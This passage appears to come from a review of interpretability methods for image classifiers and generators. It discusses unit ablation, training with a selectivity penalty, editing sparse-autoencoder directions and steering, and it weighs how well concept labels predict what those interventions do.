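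| Units removed | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important to "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four units, which Network Dissection labelled as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced accuracy to 64.0%. The pattern held for the other classes too. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, whereas removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

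The 20 units also affect classes other than ski resorts. A fall of 0.7 points in overall accuracy adds up to about 256 points across 365 classes, and a single class can lose at most 100. Snow and mountains presumably help the network recognise other scenes as well.

These results counter the complaint that the effects are too small to matter. They don't quite meet Freiesleben's second condition, though, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by how much removing them harmed the network's performance, not by their labels. To meet it, one would have to remove every unit labelled "snow" and check that the network could no longer use snow to recognise anything.

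### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what a finished network relies on, but the network could perhaps have learned to do without it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average class selectivity of the units)

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. The term covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, whose units have to be selective. For each setting, 20 networks were trained from different random starts.

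A ResNet18 trained in the ordinary way on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Penalising selectivity with α at −1 reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and lost about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of about 20.

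Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value they tried, and at an α of 5 the ResNet18 reached only about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty by keeping its selectivity in combinations of units, which the penalty doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity, and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In those layers, which researchers most often try to explain, selectivity may therefore have moved from single units to combinations of units.

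The results are strong evidence that these networks don't need units devoted to single classes. They are weaker evidence about units that match concepts, because a network with low class selectivity could still have units for concepts that many classes share, such as fur or snow. They also don't show that an ordinary network doesn't use its selective units, since a network trained under a penalty may have found another solution.

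### Editing learned directions

The same test applies to the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) first visualised a direction and then edited the network with it. He trained an autoencoder on the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-18, which he had adapted to ten classes such as "church", "golf ball" and "petrol pump". For each class, he picked the direction with the largest average activation. Activation maximisation for the "golf ball" direction produced round objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture.

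He then changed the weights between that layer and the class scores:

w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here w is the weight from one unit to one class, c is how much the direction contributes to that unit, and α is the strength of the edit. If w is 0.8 and c is 0.5, an α of 1 halves the weight to 0.4, and an α of 2 reduces it to 0. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the direction instead.

Suppressing the "church" direction reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. In a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, either suppressing "church" or strengthening "golf ball" changed the network's answer from "church" to "golf ball". A vision transformer gave similar results. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the edits had a larger effect on classes they did not target.

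This is weaker evidence about the direction than it seems. The layer feeds straight into the class scores, and Flovik selected the direction because it was the most active one for churches, so suppressing it was almost certain to make the network worse at recognising them. The edit also weakens whole units, each of which may contribute to several directions. For comparison, he adapted ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, and it suppressed the class just as well using only the activations from a single image of the class and no learned direction.

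Flovik also measures how much a class relies on a direction by finding the α at which the class's score, leaving out a constant term, reaches zero. The measure excludes images whose score never reaches zero. Suppose two units contribute 3 and 1 to the "church" score, and the direction involves only the first. No edit can bring the score below 1, so the image is excluded, even though the network can recognise the church without the direction. The measure may therefore overstate how much a class relies on its main direction.

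His more revealing example is a direction that responds to towers. The photographs that activated it most were of churches and tower-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, probably because the network can recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, although nothing in the photographs suggested that it would.

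Results from other vision models are mixed. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how precisely changing a single neuron or autoencoder direction steers CLIP's output, and found that only 10% to 15% of each were steerable. An autoencoder has many more directions than the layer has neurons, so it still added thousands of ways to steer the model. Suppressing selected directions also made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks, in which a written word in the picture misleads the model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports reliable control over a diffusion model's pictures. But *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that steering an image generator with ordinary autoencoder directions tended to produce noisy pictures,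 and that its own modified design did better.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) intervened on the image instead, by blurring the regions where selected directions were active. This reduced an aircraft classifier's evidence for the right class more than blurring random regions did. The regions therefore matter, but the network could be using them through other directions. The paper concludes that single directions aren't necessarily decisive.

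### Whether the explanation predicted the effect

Concept scores predicted the effects of ablation to some extent. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues found that ablating units with a higher IoU tended to lower accuracy more on the worst-affected class, although class selectivity predicted this drop better. Ablating these units also tended to lower overall accuracy less. The total size of a unit's weights, which contains no information about what the unit means, predicted both drops.

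They also tried to predict which class would be harmed most by ablating a given unit. They trained a simple classifier on ablations from three copies of the network, using each unit's IoU with all 1,198 concepts. For the 512 conv5 units of two other copies, it picked the right class out of 365 in 38.7% of cases. This is far better than guessing, and it was right for three more units than a classifier that used class selectivity. The scores therefore contain information about a unit's role. However, the prediction was wrong for most units, and it used the full list of scores, not just the top one.

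Bau and colleagues found that the units with the highest IoU were important to many classes, while units important to one class or none matched concepts less well. This helps reconcile the earlier results. A snow detector that contributes to a dozen kinds of scene would have low class selectivity and a high IoU, and removing it would moderately reduce accuracy on several of them.

Their clearest test of concept scores used a network that generates pictures of churches. They switched off the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for "tree". Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. They had chosen the units by label alone, and removing them had the expected effect. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also be able to produce trees. The effect of switching units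 on also depended on the surroundings, as 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or sky. A generator is also an easier case than a classifier, because its units help to produce the objects that the labels name.

There is less evidence for pictures. Zhou and colleagues say that the classes hurt most by removing a unit match its exemplars very well. Their examples support this (removing the waterfall unit also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring"), but they show only a handful of units. The tower direction in *SALVE* is a counterexample, because its exemplars did not indicate that the petrol pump class would be hurt and the church class would not. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) adds that exemplars may fail for directions that don't correspond to one place in the image. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026)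 cites studies in which steering a direction had effects not predicted by the inputs that activate it, or even pushed the output the wrong way.

None of these studies showed people a feature visualisation and asked them which class the network would recognise less accurately without the unit. Researchers could adapt the forced-choice task by replacing the two query photographs with the names of two classes, only one of which the network recognised less accurately after the ablation.
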